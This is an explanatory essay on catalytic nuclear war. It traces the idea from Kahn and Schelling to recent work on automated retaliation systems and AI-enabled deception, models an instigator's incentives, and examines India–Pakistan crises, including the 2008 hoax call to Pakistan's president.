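# Catalytic nuclear war: how third parties could exploit automated retaliation systems

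## What catalytic nuclear war is and where the idea came from

A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately sets off, for example by making one of them believe that the other has attacked it. The third party may be a government or a non-state group. The name is a metaphor from chemistry. Hayes (2018) explains in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being used up, and that a tiny amount is often enough. No such war has happened. Strategists began to worry about one in the 1950s, and they are worrying again as nuclear states automate more of the systems that control their weapons.

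Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) gives an early picture of how a minor state's bomb might lead to a war between great powers. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) retells the plot. Albania drops a bomb on Naples, and then a bomb from an unknown sender falls on Tel Aviv. The Americans and the British make gestures at Cairo, Cairo responds by bombing Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia. Someone had to make that last decision within minutes, and the survivors in Canberra think he got it wrong. China takes the opportunity to finish off Russia, and by then whoever is in charge lacks the organisation to stop the war.

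Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, thought the story was perhaps too easy. It mixes false alarms, misunderstandings and small nuclear states with two large countries that were planning a war anyway, so almost any combination would have produced a disaster. It is also not quite a catalytic war, since in Schelling's retelling nobody bombs Washington to make America fight Russia. Still, the story has what a third party would need to start one: a bomb of unknown origin, a few minutes to decide, and leaders who may retaliate against the wrong country.

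### Catalytic war and its near relatives

The strategist Herman Kahn, also of RAND, gave the standard definition in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960). In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately starts a war between the two major powers "for reasons of its own". This differs from accidental war, which begins with something nobody intended.

A false alarm is the usual example of how a nuclear war could start by accident. *Accidental War*, an essay by Goldstein and Miller from about 1962, begins with a newspaper report of one. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a key electronic system failed at the North American air defence command. For four minutes the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force, thought the country might be under nuclear attack. Crews around the world rushed planes loaded with hydrogen bombs on to the runways. The commander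 suspected a signal failure and did not alert the President.

A false alarm is an accident, but in a catalytic war a third party would deliberately supply forged evidence of an attack or carry out a false-flag attack, which is a real attack made to look like someone else's. This difference matters in practice. Engineers can reduce false alarms by adding a second, independent sensor, because two unrelated faults rarely happen at the same moment, but a forger who knows about the second sensor can try to fool both.

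Unauthorised launch, which Kahn classes as accidental war, also differs from catalytic war. It occurs when someone inside a nuclear force uses its weapons without permission. Kahn and Schelling both took their example from another novel, Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American general with an incurable illness decides to settle the Soviet problem for good and gets round the safeguards meant to stop him. Such a general may want war as much as any third party would, but he needs access to the weapons, and locks, codes and two-person rules can keep him from them. These measures don't stop an outsider who deceives the lawful commanders into giving the order themselves.

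Catalytic escalation can also begin with conventional weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous weapons, distinguishes accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation and finds a risk of each in conventional fighting. An autonomous strike system might mistakenly hit a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Or a third party might hack one side's autonomous weapon in a limited war and use it to attack targets that both sides had so far avoided. The physical damage could be the same in both cases, and the state that was attacked would have trouble telling the mistake from the hack.

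The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" differently, with "catalytic posture" meaning a small nuclear state's plan to get help from a powerful patron, usually the United States. In a crisis, the small state hints that it may bring out its nuclear weapons, counting on the patron to step in first. The plan depends on the patron knowing exactly who is making the threat.

Kahn described a case somewhere between the two meanings. Besides the ambitious third power that wants the two leading powers to destroy each other, he imagined a "desperate third nation" with a problem that only a larger war could solve. India, losing a war against China, might try any available method to get the United States to strike China and Russia. Or China, hard pressed over Taiwan, might tell the Russians that it would attack the United States the next day and that they might as well join in, since the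 Americans would hit them regardless. Kahn thought this kind much more likely than the ambitious kind, though he admitted that his examples sounded somewhat implausible as he had put them.

He also considered a wider definition that would count any use of military or diplomatic power to draw larger nations into a conflict. By that measure the First World War was catalytic, with Serbia and Austria as the catalysts. The wider definition covers much of diplomatic history. The narrow kind is hard to defend against because the two states at war may not know that a third party was involved, and the wider definition drops that feature.

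### Where the idea came from, and why it came back

The term was in use by 1959, when Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian scholar of international relations, published *The Rationale of Catalytic War* with Princeton's Center of International Studies. In the same year the centre brought out his *Power Politics and the Growing Nuclear Club*. The two subjects belonged together. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then had nuclear weapons, and many people expected the number to climb quickly. Goldstein and Miller cite the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who predicted that twelve countries would be able to make fissile material by 1965, and expert opinion that China would probably test a bomb between late 1962 and early 1964. (The test came in October 1964.)

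American strategists mostly had China in mind. In Hayes's reconstruction, they feared that a small nuclear power might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, emerge the least damaged of the three, and so gain relative power. Donald Kobe later turned this reasoning into a formal model.

In 1960, Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war could begin, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. He put catalytic war last, behind accident, games of "chicken", cold calculation and escalation from smaller conflicts. First, starting such a war would be so risky for the third party that it was hard to imagine a government deciding to do it. Second, and more important in his view, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt "slow reacting systems with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. A third party would have to get its deception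 past every stop, which Kahn thought difficult but not impossible for one with enough determination and resources.

That second reason is a forecast of how two governments would build their command systems, so it holds as long as they build them that way.

By 1962 Kahn was considering a future in which many states had the bomb, and he sounded less sure. *Some Problems in the Near Future* (Kahn, 1962), an extract from his book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, lists "Catalytic and Anonymous War" as a separate danger of nuclear spread. If missiles from submarines destroyed two of a country's cities, and several nations owned submarines of that type, the victim presumably could not tell which of them had fired. An obvious suspect would only make the attack safer for someone else to carry out. Private groups could attempt the same thing with suitcase bombs.

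Kahn's list also includes "arranged accidents". A large power that wanted to crush a small nuclear state could fake a missile launch by that state and then disarm it by force, with general approval. The war would not be catalytic, because the large power is one of the two belligerents, but it would use the same technique to deceive world opinion.

The fear faded during the 1960s. Hayes attributes this to both superpowers' obvious ability to devastate any small state that tried to set them against each other. This is Kahn's first reason again, and the threat deters an instigator only if he expects the survivors to find out who he was. The fear left Washington and Moscow with a shared motive for keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

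Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and several states suddenly had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan built up their forces in quick succession, and North Korea followed more slowly. Attention also moved from governments to terrorists. In 2010 Robert Ayson, a scholar of strategic studies, argued that a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, could conceivably begin a chain of events that ended in a massive exchange between nuclear states. Hayes, who builds on Ayson, considers terrorism the possible cause of inadvertent nuclear war that governments can least directly control. Strategic analysts put the chance of a nuclear war between states at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, but Hayes says these figures have no objective basis. Kahn had similarly written in 1960 that nobody could realistically estimate the probability of accidental war, and that even one chance in a hundred each year would be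 too high to live with indefinitely.

The more recent revival concerns computers. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, grants that many people considered the old concept unworkable but argues that technology has changed this. A third party once needed a nuclear weapon, or at least a radioactive "dirty bomb", but Johnson argues that interfering with information may now be enough. His summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, begins with a 2016 incident in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and the Israeli defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

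A minister's tweet is far short of a launch order, and Johnson describes deceptions that end in war only in scenarios he labels fictional. His case rests on what the new tools could do. Other writers have still taken up the category. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks essay that applies Schelling's ideas to the age of AI, lists catalytic escalation alongside the accidental and inadvertent kinds as a matter of course.

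### Schelling's argument about accidents and decisions

Schelling's 1960 article focuses on what has to happen after a trigger for war to begin, whereas most of this literature focuses on what the trigger might be. "Accidents do not cause war," he writes. "Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen, a bomb that falls out of an aircraft or mischief by a third party can only prompt somebody to decide. Preventing accidents is therefore only part of the remedy, and the rest is constraining the decisions that follow them.

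Schelling concludes from this that accidental war is a problem of deterrence like any other. Deterrence normally means persuading an enemy that starting a war would leave him worse off than peace. But a leader who has just seen an ambiguous signal is weighing a war that he starts against a much worse one that, for all he knows, the other side is about to start. Striking first can then look like the cautious choice.

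Schelling uses no symbols, but the comparison is simple enough to write down. Let *F* be the loss a leader expects in a war he begins, *S* the larger loss he expects if the enemy strikes first, and *p* the probability that the enemy will strike if he waits. Count peace as no loss at all. Striking first then looks better when

*p* × *S* > *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/*S*.

If striking first would halve the damage, *F*/*S* is one half, and the leader will be tempted to strike once he thinks an attack more likely than not. If striking first would save him only a tenth of the damage, he should wait until he is 90 per cent sure an attack is coming. A third party tries to push *p*, the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack, over this threshold. The threshold depends on the weapons the two sides have built.

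Schelling dwells on a dilemma that follows from this. If the United States improves its ability to strike first, this may not matter much in calm times, when Soviet leaders have little reason to expect a surprise attack. In a crisis, however, it raises their *S*, lowers their threshold and makes waiting more frightening. The damage the United States could do in a first strike does not deter them then, and may lead them to attack sooner.

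Schelling says the idea of accidental war rests on the premise that whoever starts the war gains an enormous advantage, and that each side knows the other is thinking about this. Without that premise, it is hard to see how an accident or a trick could bring on a full-scale war, because a government that loses nothing by waiting an hour can wait for better evidence. But if an hour's delay could mean losing everything, a government that receives a false alarm is under terrible pressure to attack, and it knows that its enemy feels the same pressure. It may strike because it expects the enemy, fearing an attack, to strike first.

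In one of Kahn's examples, an American submarine accidentally fires missiles at the United States, and its commander reports the mistake before they land. The Americans now know the truth, but the Soviets may see the explosions without knowing where the missiles came from, and may decide that waiting for the American reaction is too dangerous. The Americans could foresee this and might think it safer to attack than to spend precious minutes persuading Moscow that they know it is innocent. Each government therefore needs to know what the other believes as well as what happened. Kahn still placed this kind of war low on his list, because he expected leaders who were consciously in control of events to hold back from launching an attack, even at some risk to themselves.

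Schelling's remedy is to reduce the pressure to act quickly. A country whose retaliatory weapons can survive a surprise attack need not respond to an ambiguous signal at once. Its enemy, knowing this, is less afraid of a rash decision and can be calmer too. Schelling therefore distinguishes a system prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air may well cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but it could still lower the risk of war. Airborne bombers are safe from a surprise attack on their bases, so their owner has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

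Schelling's argument extends to third parties because a government that does not depend on instant reaction can take a few minutes "to check on the origin of accidents or mischief", and so can its enemy. The two can also tell each other that neither is treating the incident as an attack. Schelling acknowledges the objection that a country that shows it would fight a nuclear war with restraint may make such a war look less terrible in advance, and so weaken deterrence in ordinary times. He calls this objection valid but not necessarily conclusive, and he still prefers forces that do not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

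### Warning, retaliation and automation

The hurry that worried Schelling comes from how states detect and respond to an attack. Nuclear command and control is the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state decides on nuclear use and orders it. Early warning is the part used to detect an attack. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of missiles while their engines burn, and radars follow the missiles or their warheads later in flight. Both can warn of an apparent attack before anything explodes. Schelling also mentions a "bomb-alarm" system, new in 1960, to report nuclear explosions on American soil the instant they occurred.

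A state that launches on warning fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any incoming missile lands. Its missiles leave the ground before the enemy can destroy them, so even a vulnerable force can deter. But the leaders must act within minutes on sensor readings alone. Goldstein and Miller put the time left for manoeuvre at less than fifteen minutes, whereas Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, could assume several weeks. Leaders who launch on a false alarm start a nuclear war by mistake, but if they wait and the attack is real, they may have nothing left to launch.

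The alternative is to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded. An explosion over a city is much firmer evidence of an attack than a warning, which may be a false alarm. But the evidence about who carried out the attack may be no better than before, as in Kahn's case of the two cities and the submarines. Working out who attacked is called attribution, and a state can take time over it only if enough of its weapons, and enough of the people authorized to use them, survive the attack.

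Schelling saw that even if fast warning equipment works perfectly, the leader may be "too indecisive, or too wise" to match the speed of a computer. One answer is to let the computer decide. An automated retaliation system launches nuclear weapons, or releases the authority to launch them, when set conditions (its trigger rule) are met, with little or no human decision at that moment. The rule can depend on warning of an attack, on detonations, or on some combination of the two. A third party could hope to use false readings to satisfy a rule based on warning, but would need real explosions, or a convincing imitation of them, to satisfy one based on detonations.

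Kahn's "Doomsday Machine" of 1960 is the simplest example. He imagined a 10-billion-dollar device that could destroy the earth, buried thousands of feet underground and linked by computer to thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would go off. Kahn judged it against six qualities that a deterrent should have. He found it frightening, inexorable, persuasive and probably cheap. He also thought it was less prone to accidents than existing forces, because so simple a machine had little that could go wrong. It failed on the sixth quality, control, because once the bombs had exploded there was "no chance of human intervention, control, and final decision".

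The rule in this example counts explosions regardless of who caused them. Kahn discusses coding errors and unauthorised use, but not the possibility that someone other than the Soviet Union sets off the five bombs. He also considers a more elaborate version, with a computer that stays well informed about world affairs and a published list of everything the Soviets must not do. This version fails because nobody can draw the lines clearly enough, and the first difference of interpretation would blow up the world.

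He meant these machines partly as satire. In two years of briefings, he found that almost all senior officers and civilian officials rejected the idea, and that the few people it attracted were mostly scientists and engineers, which disturbed him. The Soviet Union later came closer to the idea than those briefings suggested, with a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automation and nuclear threats, classes it as semiautonomous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent and adds that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The paper also concedes that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational. Human control can also be weaker than it looks because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.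 Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute warns that overconfident operators may then let false alarms go unnoticed.

So we can't take the superiority of human judgement for granted. Goldstein and Miller expected an accidental war to come from fallible people rather than defective weapons, and in Shute's novel a person chose the wrong target. Kahn and Schelling trusted people more, provided they had time, and Kahn doubted that a third party could start a war mainly because there were so many points at which somebody might hesitate. An automated retaliation system replaces most of those points with a rule. The claim to test is that if the rule is fixed and outsiders can discover it, they can trigger it more easily than they could provoke human decision-makers, who can pause and investigate.

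## Why a third party would start a war between others

Kahn ranked catalytic war below every other route to nuclear war, partly because he found it hard to imagine a government choosing to start one. Later writers have suggested possible motives. A weak state could improve its position relative to stronger ones, or a state losing a local war could draw in a powerful patron. Someone with a grievance might want revenge, and a few sects would welcome the end of the world. These instigators differ in how much they fear punishment, which largely determines whether they would be tempted to exploit an automated retaliation system.

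### What the instigator might want

The American strategists who worried about China were thinking about relative power, which a small state can gain even from a war that harms everyone. Suppose two great powers each have a strength of 100 and a third state has 10, which is under 5 per cent of the total. War cuts the great powers to 10 each, while fallout and lost trade cut the third state to 8. The third state is weaker, but it now holds almost 29 per cent of the remaining strength. Few governments care only about their share of power, but one that did would count this as a success.

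The strategy of provoking a war between others is older than nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer calls it "bait and bleed", and one of his examples is Catherine the Great of Russia, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was racking her brains to push Vienna and Berlin into French affairs. She admitted to wanting a war between others, but a war at that time could not have destroyed her capital within an hour.

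A state that wants to draw its patron into a war has different incentives. Kahn's "desperate third nation" weighs a larger war against the defeat it already expects, so the threat of punishment deters it less. But it mostly wants to be rescued. If the patron's conventional forces could save it, a nuclear exchange would be far more than it needed, and a patron that discovered the deception might abandon it.

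Revenge and apocalyptic belief remove more of the usual restraints. Hayes lists revenge and desperation among the choices by allies or enemies that could lead to inadvertent nuclear war. An avenger too weak to do much harm to a nuclear state could try to turn another state's arsenal on it. Apocalyptic groups count the destruction itself as a gain. Hayes notes that a cult in Northeast Asia has already tried to get nuclear weapons (this was Aum Shinrikyo, in Japan), although a group that wants a bomb may not want to trick two governments into using theirs.

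Much of the recent literature passes over motive. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, the short version of Johnson's argument, mentions "nefarious goals" and an "apocalyptic worldview", but none of its three fictional scenarios explains what the instigator hopes to gain from the war.

Past attacks on nuclear sites give a rough idea of who might want to start such a war. Hayes cites a survey of eighty attacks between 1961 and 2016 on facilities that held nuclear materials. Ethno-nationalists and secular utopians each accounted for about a quarter of the attacks, and the motive for another quarter was unknown. Religious motives accounted for 11 per cent and state sponsorship for 1 per cent. Attacking a reactor differs from starting a war between two states, so these shares don't apply directly. They do suggest that most attackers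 have political goals and would need to survive to benefit from achieving them.

### Kobe's model

In *A theory of catalytic war*, Kobe (1962) put the relative-gain argument into game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to Hayes, he gave each country five matrices, or tables of values, that together defined how it would fare: suspicion, retaliation, destruction, the utility of a catalytic war, and casualties.

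To see how tables of this kind would fit together, suppose there are three nuclear powers and one of them, C, is considering a secret strike on another, A.

- Suspicion covers whom A would blame. If A blames C, the plan has failed.
- Retaliation covers what A would do to the suspect. If A blames B and strikes it, B presumably strikes back.
- Destruction covers the damage that these exchanges do to each country, C included.
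- Casualties are the dead in each country.
- Utility is what the whole outcome is worth to C, compared with leaving things alone.

C attacks if the last figure is in its favour. The model needs at least three nuclear powers, because with only two, the victim would have just one foreign suspect and C could not shift the blame. This is one reason the idea developed alongside fears that nuclear weapons would spread. Three nuclear powers form three pairs, each with one nuclear-armed outsider. Today's nine form 36 pairs with seven outsiders each, which makes 252 combinations of pair and outsider, though most are absurd.

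Kobe also assumed that the attacker could shift the blame to another nuclear power. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) doubts this, given what intelligence services can do, and calls the approach "largely irrelevant". It also objects that Kobe gave no probability of nuclear war, only the conditions under which a game theorist would choose a sneak attack.

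The second complaint is fair, but a model that gives no probability can still help show which changes would make an attempt more attractive. The strength of the first complaint depends on timing. Investigators can't always identify the attacker, and even when they can, they have to do so before the victim retaliates. An instigator must keep up the deception for a month if the victim's government will wait that long, but only for minutes if an automated system will fire within minutes, though he also needs some hope that nobody works out the truth afterwards.

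### When an attempt would pay

A simpler condition can include the probabilities that Kobe left out. (The letters *p* and *F* meant other things in Schelling's comparison.) An instigator who coolly weighs gains against losses will make an attempt if

*p*(*B* − *F*) − *qL* − *c* > 0.

Here *p* is the chance that war follows, *B* is what the instigator gains from the war, and *F* is the harm the war does to him. The chance that somebody identifies him is *q*, and *L* is what he loses if they do. He also loses *c* by making the attempt, whether or not it works. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

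This example illustrates the condition with invented numbers, setting *B* − *F* at 100 and *c* at 1. Against human decision-makers, one attempt in a hundred leads to war, and the victims identify the instigator half the time. Against an automated retaliation system, three attempts in ten lead to war, and the victims identify the instigator only one time in ten, because the system fires before anyone has investigated and the war then destroys much of the evidence. A state that gets caught may lose its cities, so its *L* is 1,000. A group with little to lose has an *L* of 50.

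| Instigator | Human decision-makers (*p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.5) | Automated system (*p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| State (*L* = 1,000) | 1 − 500 − 1 = −500 | 30 − 100 − 1 = −71 |
| Group (*L* = 50) | 1 − 25 − 1 = −25 | 30 − 5 − 1 = +24 |

Automation raises the state's expected payoff from an attempt, but not enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The state would expect a loss even if war were certain to follow, since 100 − 100 − 1 = −1. At *p* = 0.3, the chance of identification would have to fall below 3 per cent before the state could expect to gain. For the group, automation changes the expected payoff from negative to positive. On these numbers, automation matters most for the actors who are hardest to deter, and a government that adopts it with only rival states in mind could overlook the actors for whom it makes an attempt worthwhile.

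The assumption that automation helps the culprit hide matters less than it appears to. If *q* stays at 0.5 against the automated system, the group still comes out ahead, at +4. Its decision changes because *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.3, and nobody has measured either figure. With *q* at 0.1, the group would break even at a *p* of only 0.06, so a much smaller rise could also change its decision. An instigator who thought he was equally likely to face either kind of system would average −25 and +24, giving −0.5, and would narrowly decide not to act.

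The value of *p* also changes over time. Hayes expects a disguised attack to have the most effect when nuclear-armed states are already close to war, or when a disaster such as the Fukushima reactor accident has overstretched their leaders and intelligence agencies. He also uses a distinction between patient nuclear terrorists, who will spend years acquiring a weapon, and opportunists, who want quick results. An opportunist can wait for others to cause a crisis.

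### The instigator's own exposure

The usual objection is that the instigator would suffer too. The superpowers could destroy any state that tried to start such a war, and fallout and climate effects would reach everyone else. In the condition, the threat of punishment falls under *L* and the effects of the war itself fall under *F*, and the two work differently.

Hayes argues that the threat of punishment ended the American fear of China, but he also doubts that the fear was ever well founded. He thinks it reflected a dismissive American view of the rationality of China's leaders, who would soon have two nuclear enemies aiming at their cities. The fear also eased as China settled on a small deterrent force and toned down its nuclear threats after the Cultural Revolution. Hayes says a state vulnerable to nuclear retaliation would be "highly irrational" to attempt a catalytic strike.

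The damage from the war itself may be an even stronger restraint. If *F* is larger than *B*, the instigator loses by succeeding, and a higher *p* increases its expected loss. For a state that would gain 100 from the war but suffer 300 from its effects, the first term of the condition is −2 against human decision-makers and −60 against the automated system. Such a state has a strong reason not to provoke a system that fires easily, and might warn the system's owner if it learned of another party's plot. The National Academies date the first studies of nuclear winter to the 1980s, about twenty years after Kobe wrote. Those studies indicated that a nuclear war could disrupt food production worldwide, which the strategists who pictured a small power sitting out the war with modest damage had not taken into account.

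This argument applies only partly to non-state actors. A group without territory has no cities for an enemy to threaten, and some of its members may be willing to die. Hayes describes such groups as a "fifth tier" of nuclear actors, below four tiers of states, and thinks the controls states have built to restrain one another are poorly suited to these groups' methods.

Yet Hayes also writes that the non-state catalyst "is almost assured of discovery and destruction", either in the attack itself or in the hunt that follows, unless the attack wipes out the target's government. Setting *q* to 1 in the example changes the group's +24 to −21. That prospect would deter a group that values its survival at 50, but not one that values it below 29, as people planning to die in the attack might.

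Hayes doubts the first step too. A terrorist nuclear explosion alone would not destroy a nuclear-armed state, and he thinks it more likely to start a conventional war, particularly if the group turned out to have state backing. Other events would have to coincide before anyone else used nuclear weapons. He assumes that people decide at each stage how far to go. An automated system set to treat a single explosion as an attack would launch nuclear weapons without a conventional war first.

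A group that wants a nuclear weapon also needs money, expertise, a safe haven, the stamina to learn from failure and the ability to plan over decades, according to Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher whom Hayes cites. Ackerman found five violent groups that had carried out complex engineering projects. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, commenting on a draft of Hayes's paper, said that researchers still did not know why terrorists had not moved on to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but that conventional terrorism seemed to serve them well enough.

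Johnson argues that a group may no longer need a bomb if it can corrupt the information that leaders rely on. His Modern War Institute article concedes that a cyberattack on early-warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make such attacks easier. So groups that are hard to deter often lack the means, while states with the means have more to lose. A state can try to reduce its risk by working through a group. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a government hires hackers to plant a fake video that sets two of its rivals against each other. If the plan works, the state keeps its own *q* low and shifts the risk to someone else.

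### Evidence from India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are the best place to look for real instigators. Militant attacks on India have repeatedly brought the two countries to the edge of war. India mobilised its army after gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001. In November 2008 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai for sixty hours. *The 2008 Mumbai Terrorist Attacks* (2014), a monograph from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counts the resulting crisis as the fourth since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Pakistan's foreign minister was in India for peace talks at the time, and a hoax call to Pakistan's president added to the alarm.

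These attackers did not necessarily need to hide. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström model a provocateur whose aims everyone knows. Two leaders must each choose a hawkish or a peaceful action, and neither knows how much the other dislikes conflict. Before they choose, the provocateur, an extremist who knows one country's leader well, takes a public action.

Some more invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose a leader loses 10 points if he stays peaceful while his rival is hawkish. If he acts hawkishly he loses 5, but he gets 2 back if he catches a peaceful rival off guard. Being hawkish therefore leaves him 5 points better off against a hawkish rival and 3 points worse off against a peaceful one, so he should turn hawkish once he thinks the chance of a hawkish rival is above 37.5 per cent. A provocation that raises his estimate from 30 to 50 per cent changes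 his decision, and the rival can foresee this and prepare for it. Whoever stages the provocation is deliberately stirring up the mutual fear that Schelling described.

In the model, the extremist provokes the rival only when his own leader is a "weak moderate", who would have stayed peaceful but turns hawkish out of fear. If the extremist does not provoke the rival, the rival concludes that the leader is not a weak moderate and becomes more hawkish anyway. The extremist's presence makes conflict more likely in both cases, and even the most hawkish leaders would be better off without him. Provocation fails if a leader gains more from being aggressive toward a peaceful rival than he loses from being peaceful toward an aggressive one, because a leader who expects aggression then backs down.

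The model's provocateur wants his own country to be aggressive and the other one to give way. He does not want mutual destruction, so he is not quite a catalyst in Kahn's sense. The same may be true of many militants. Baliga and Sjöström write that groups sponsored by Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, "seem to deliberately inflame" the conflict, partly from hatred of India and partly because tension relieves the pressure on extremists. This is an inference from the groups' behaviour. Pakistani officials told ProPublica that the ISI does not support Lashkar.

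The closest thing to a record of a third party wanting war between others concerns Ilyas Kashmiri, whom the Combating Terrorism Center's *Al-Qa`ida’s Key Operative* describes as a key operational commander of al-Qaeda. The murdered Pakistani reporter Syed Saleem Shahzad had interviewed Kashmiri and wrote about him in a book. According to The Siasat Daily's *Ilyas Kashmiri wanted to provoke India-Pakistan war*, Shahzad reported that Kashmiri had become obsessed with provoking a war between India and Pakistan so that the Pakistani army would stop pursuing al-Qaeda. The encyclopedia entry *Ilyas Kashmiri* adds that, according to Shahzad, Kashmiri proposed the Mumbai attacks to al-Qaeda's leaders for this purpose and they approved the plan.

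If Shahzad was right, Kashmiri's armed group sought a war between two nuclear states for a practical reason, which was to get relief from an army that was closing in. That would put Kashmiri nearer to Kahn's desperate nation than to an apocalyptic sect. But the claim about his motive comes from one journalist's reporting. Asked in 2009 whether to expect more attacks like Mumbai, Kashmiri replied, "That was nothing compared to what has already been planned for the future" (*David Headley’s Guru Ilyas Kashmiri Says, Mumbai Attacks Nothing Compared To What*, 2009). He was threatening more terrorism, but he did not mention a war between India and Pakistan.

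Kashmiri's part in the Mumbai attack is also disputed. India held that Lashkar had masterminded it. Rediff (2009), an Indian news site, reported Shahzad's belief that Kashmiri had known of the plan. Indian intelligence sources thought that Kashmiri's 313 Brigade had taken part but that Lashkar had played the larger part. Court records from Chicago link Kashmiri to David Headley, who scouted the targets. Brookings' *Al Qaeda’s American Mole* interprets them as showing that Headley was closer to Kashmiri than to his contacts in Lashkar. The records are better evidence than a second-hand report, but they don't establish Kashmiri's motives.

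Other writers infer the aim from the circumstances. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, wrote in a 2016 Brookings book chapter that the attackers meant to change South Asia dramatically, "perhaps even by provoking a war". Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda Exploits Kashmir Conflict to Expand Operations to India* forecast that al-Qaeda would probably try to drive India and Pakistan apart. The 2001 attack on India's parliament certainly helped al-Qaeda, though that does not prove al-Qaeda planned it. Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, and Prospect's *How the terrorists’ tentacles spread* reports that the attack drew attention away from Tora Bora, in Afghanistan, and made it easier for Osama bin Laden to escape.

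Lashkar may also have had simpler aims. Tankel (2009) describes the group as focused mainly on liberating Kashmir and waging a wider war of its own against India. A group with those aims would attack Mumbai whether or not it expected Pakistan's army to join in.

None of these crises led to nuclear use. The latest began with a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025. India and Pakistan then fought, but agreed to a ceasefire surprisingly quickly. Wulf (2025) concludes in *Endless Strife in Kashmir* that neither side apparently wanted a long war. The dispute over Kashmir is no closer to a settlement, so another provocateur could exploit it.

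## Ways of making a false attack look real

A third party that wants two nuclear states to fight might not need gunmen or a real attack, as a provocateur in Kashmir would, if it can make one of them believe in an attack that isn't happening. The ways of doing this differ mainly in where the deception occurs. The third party can carry out a real strike and hide who did it, leaving the victim to work out who was responsible. It can put false data into the sensors or networks that a state uses to watch for attacks. It can send a message that one government mistakes for another's. Or it can publish something false and hope that officials act on it.

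Apart from the hidden strike, none of these methods requires a weapon, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

| Where the falsehood enters | What the third party needs | Who or what must accept it | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and networks | Access to closed military systems and knowledge of how they work | Warning officers and leaders, or the software itself | Getting in, and making independent sensors agree |
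| Messages between governments | A believable identity and a way to reach a senior official | One leader and a few advisers | A call back through the official channel |
| Public information | A website, a social media account or a fabricated video | Journalists and the public, then an official who acts on it | A quick denial, or a comparison with other sources |

The real cases below all involve messages or public information. For false data inside a nuclear warning system, policy writers rely on imagined scenarios.

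### The hoax call of November 2008

Late on Friday 28 November 2008, while the attack on Mumbai was still going on, a caller claiming to be Pranab Mukherjee, the Indian foreign minister, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. Pakistani staff were supposed to note the caller's number and message, check with the foreign ministry and the high commission, and only then ring back. Because of the tension over Mumbai, senior aides skipped these checks and put the caller through. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn broke the story a week later.

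Many in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war, and they advised the prime minister to hurry back from Lahore. The air force chief's plane flew to Delhi to collect the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who already had a seat on a scheduled flight that evening. Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert and flew fighter patrols with live ammunition. Security officials told reporters that India had put its own air force on alert, and one spoke of moving tens of thousands of Pakistani troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A senior official denied that this was panic, telling Dawn that war might not have been imminent but "it was not possible to take any chances". A diplomat who knew about the calls confirmed Dawn's account to Reuters.

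American officials heard about the threat from a foreign diplomat. They feared that Pakistan might attack first to forestall an Indian attack, according to a study of the crisis by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. One former White House official recalled that the call "changed everything". Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, doubted the story because the Indians had been telling her that they wanted to calm things down. But her staff couldn't reach Mukherjee, and she began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was about to go to war. He was at home in his constituency, campaigning. Rediff's *Pakistan feared India was going to war after 26/11* (2011), citing Rice's memoir, reports that he asked her whether he would be outside New Delhi if India were about to launch a war.

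By late on Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the call, the alarm had subsided. President Bush still sent Rice to both capitals.

The two sides took longer to agree on what had happened. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables, reports that an Indian foreign ministry official told the US embassy on 1 December, three days after the hoax, that Mukherjee really had called Zardari. India's national security adviser told the ambassador the same day that Mukherjee had not, and the official corrected herself two days later. She had briefly backed up the hoax, probably by honest mistake. The ambassador suspected that she had known of talking points prepared in case Zardari rang, and had assumed that the conversation took place.

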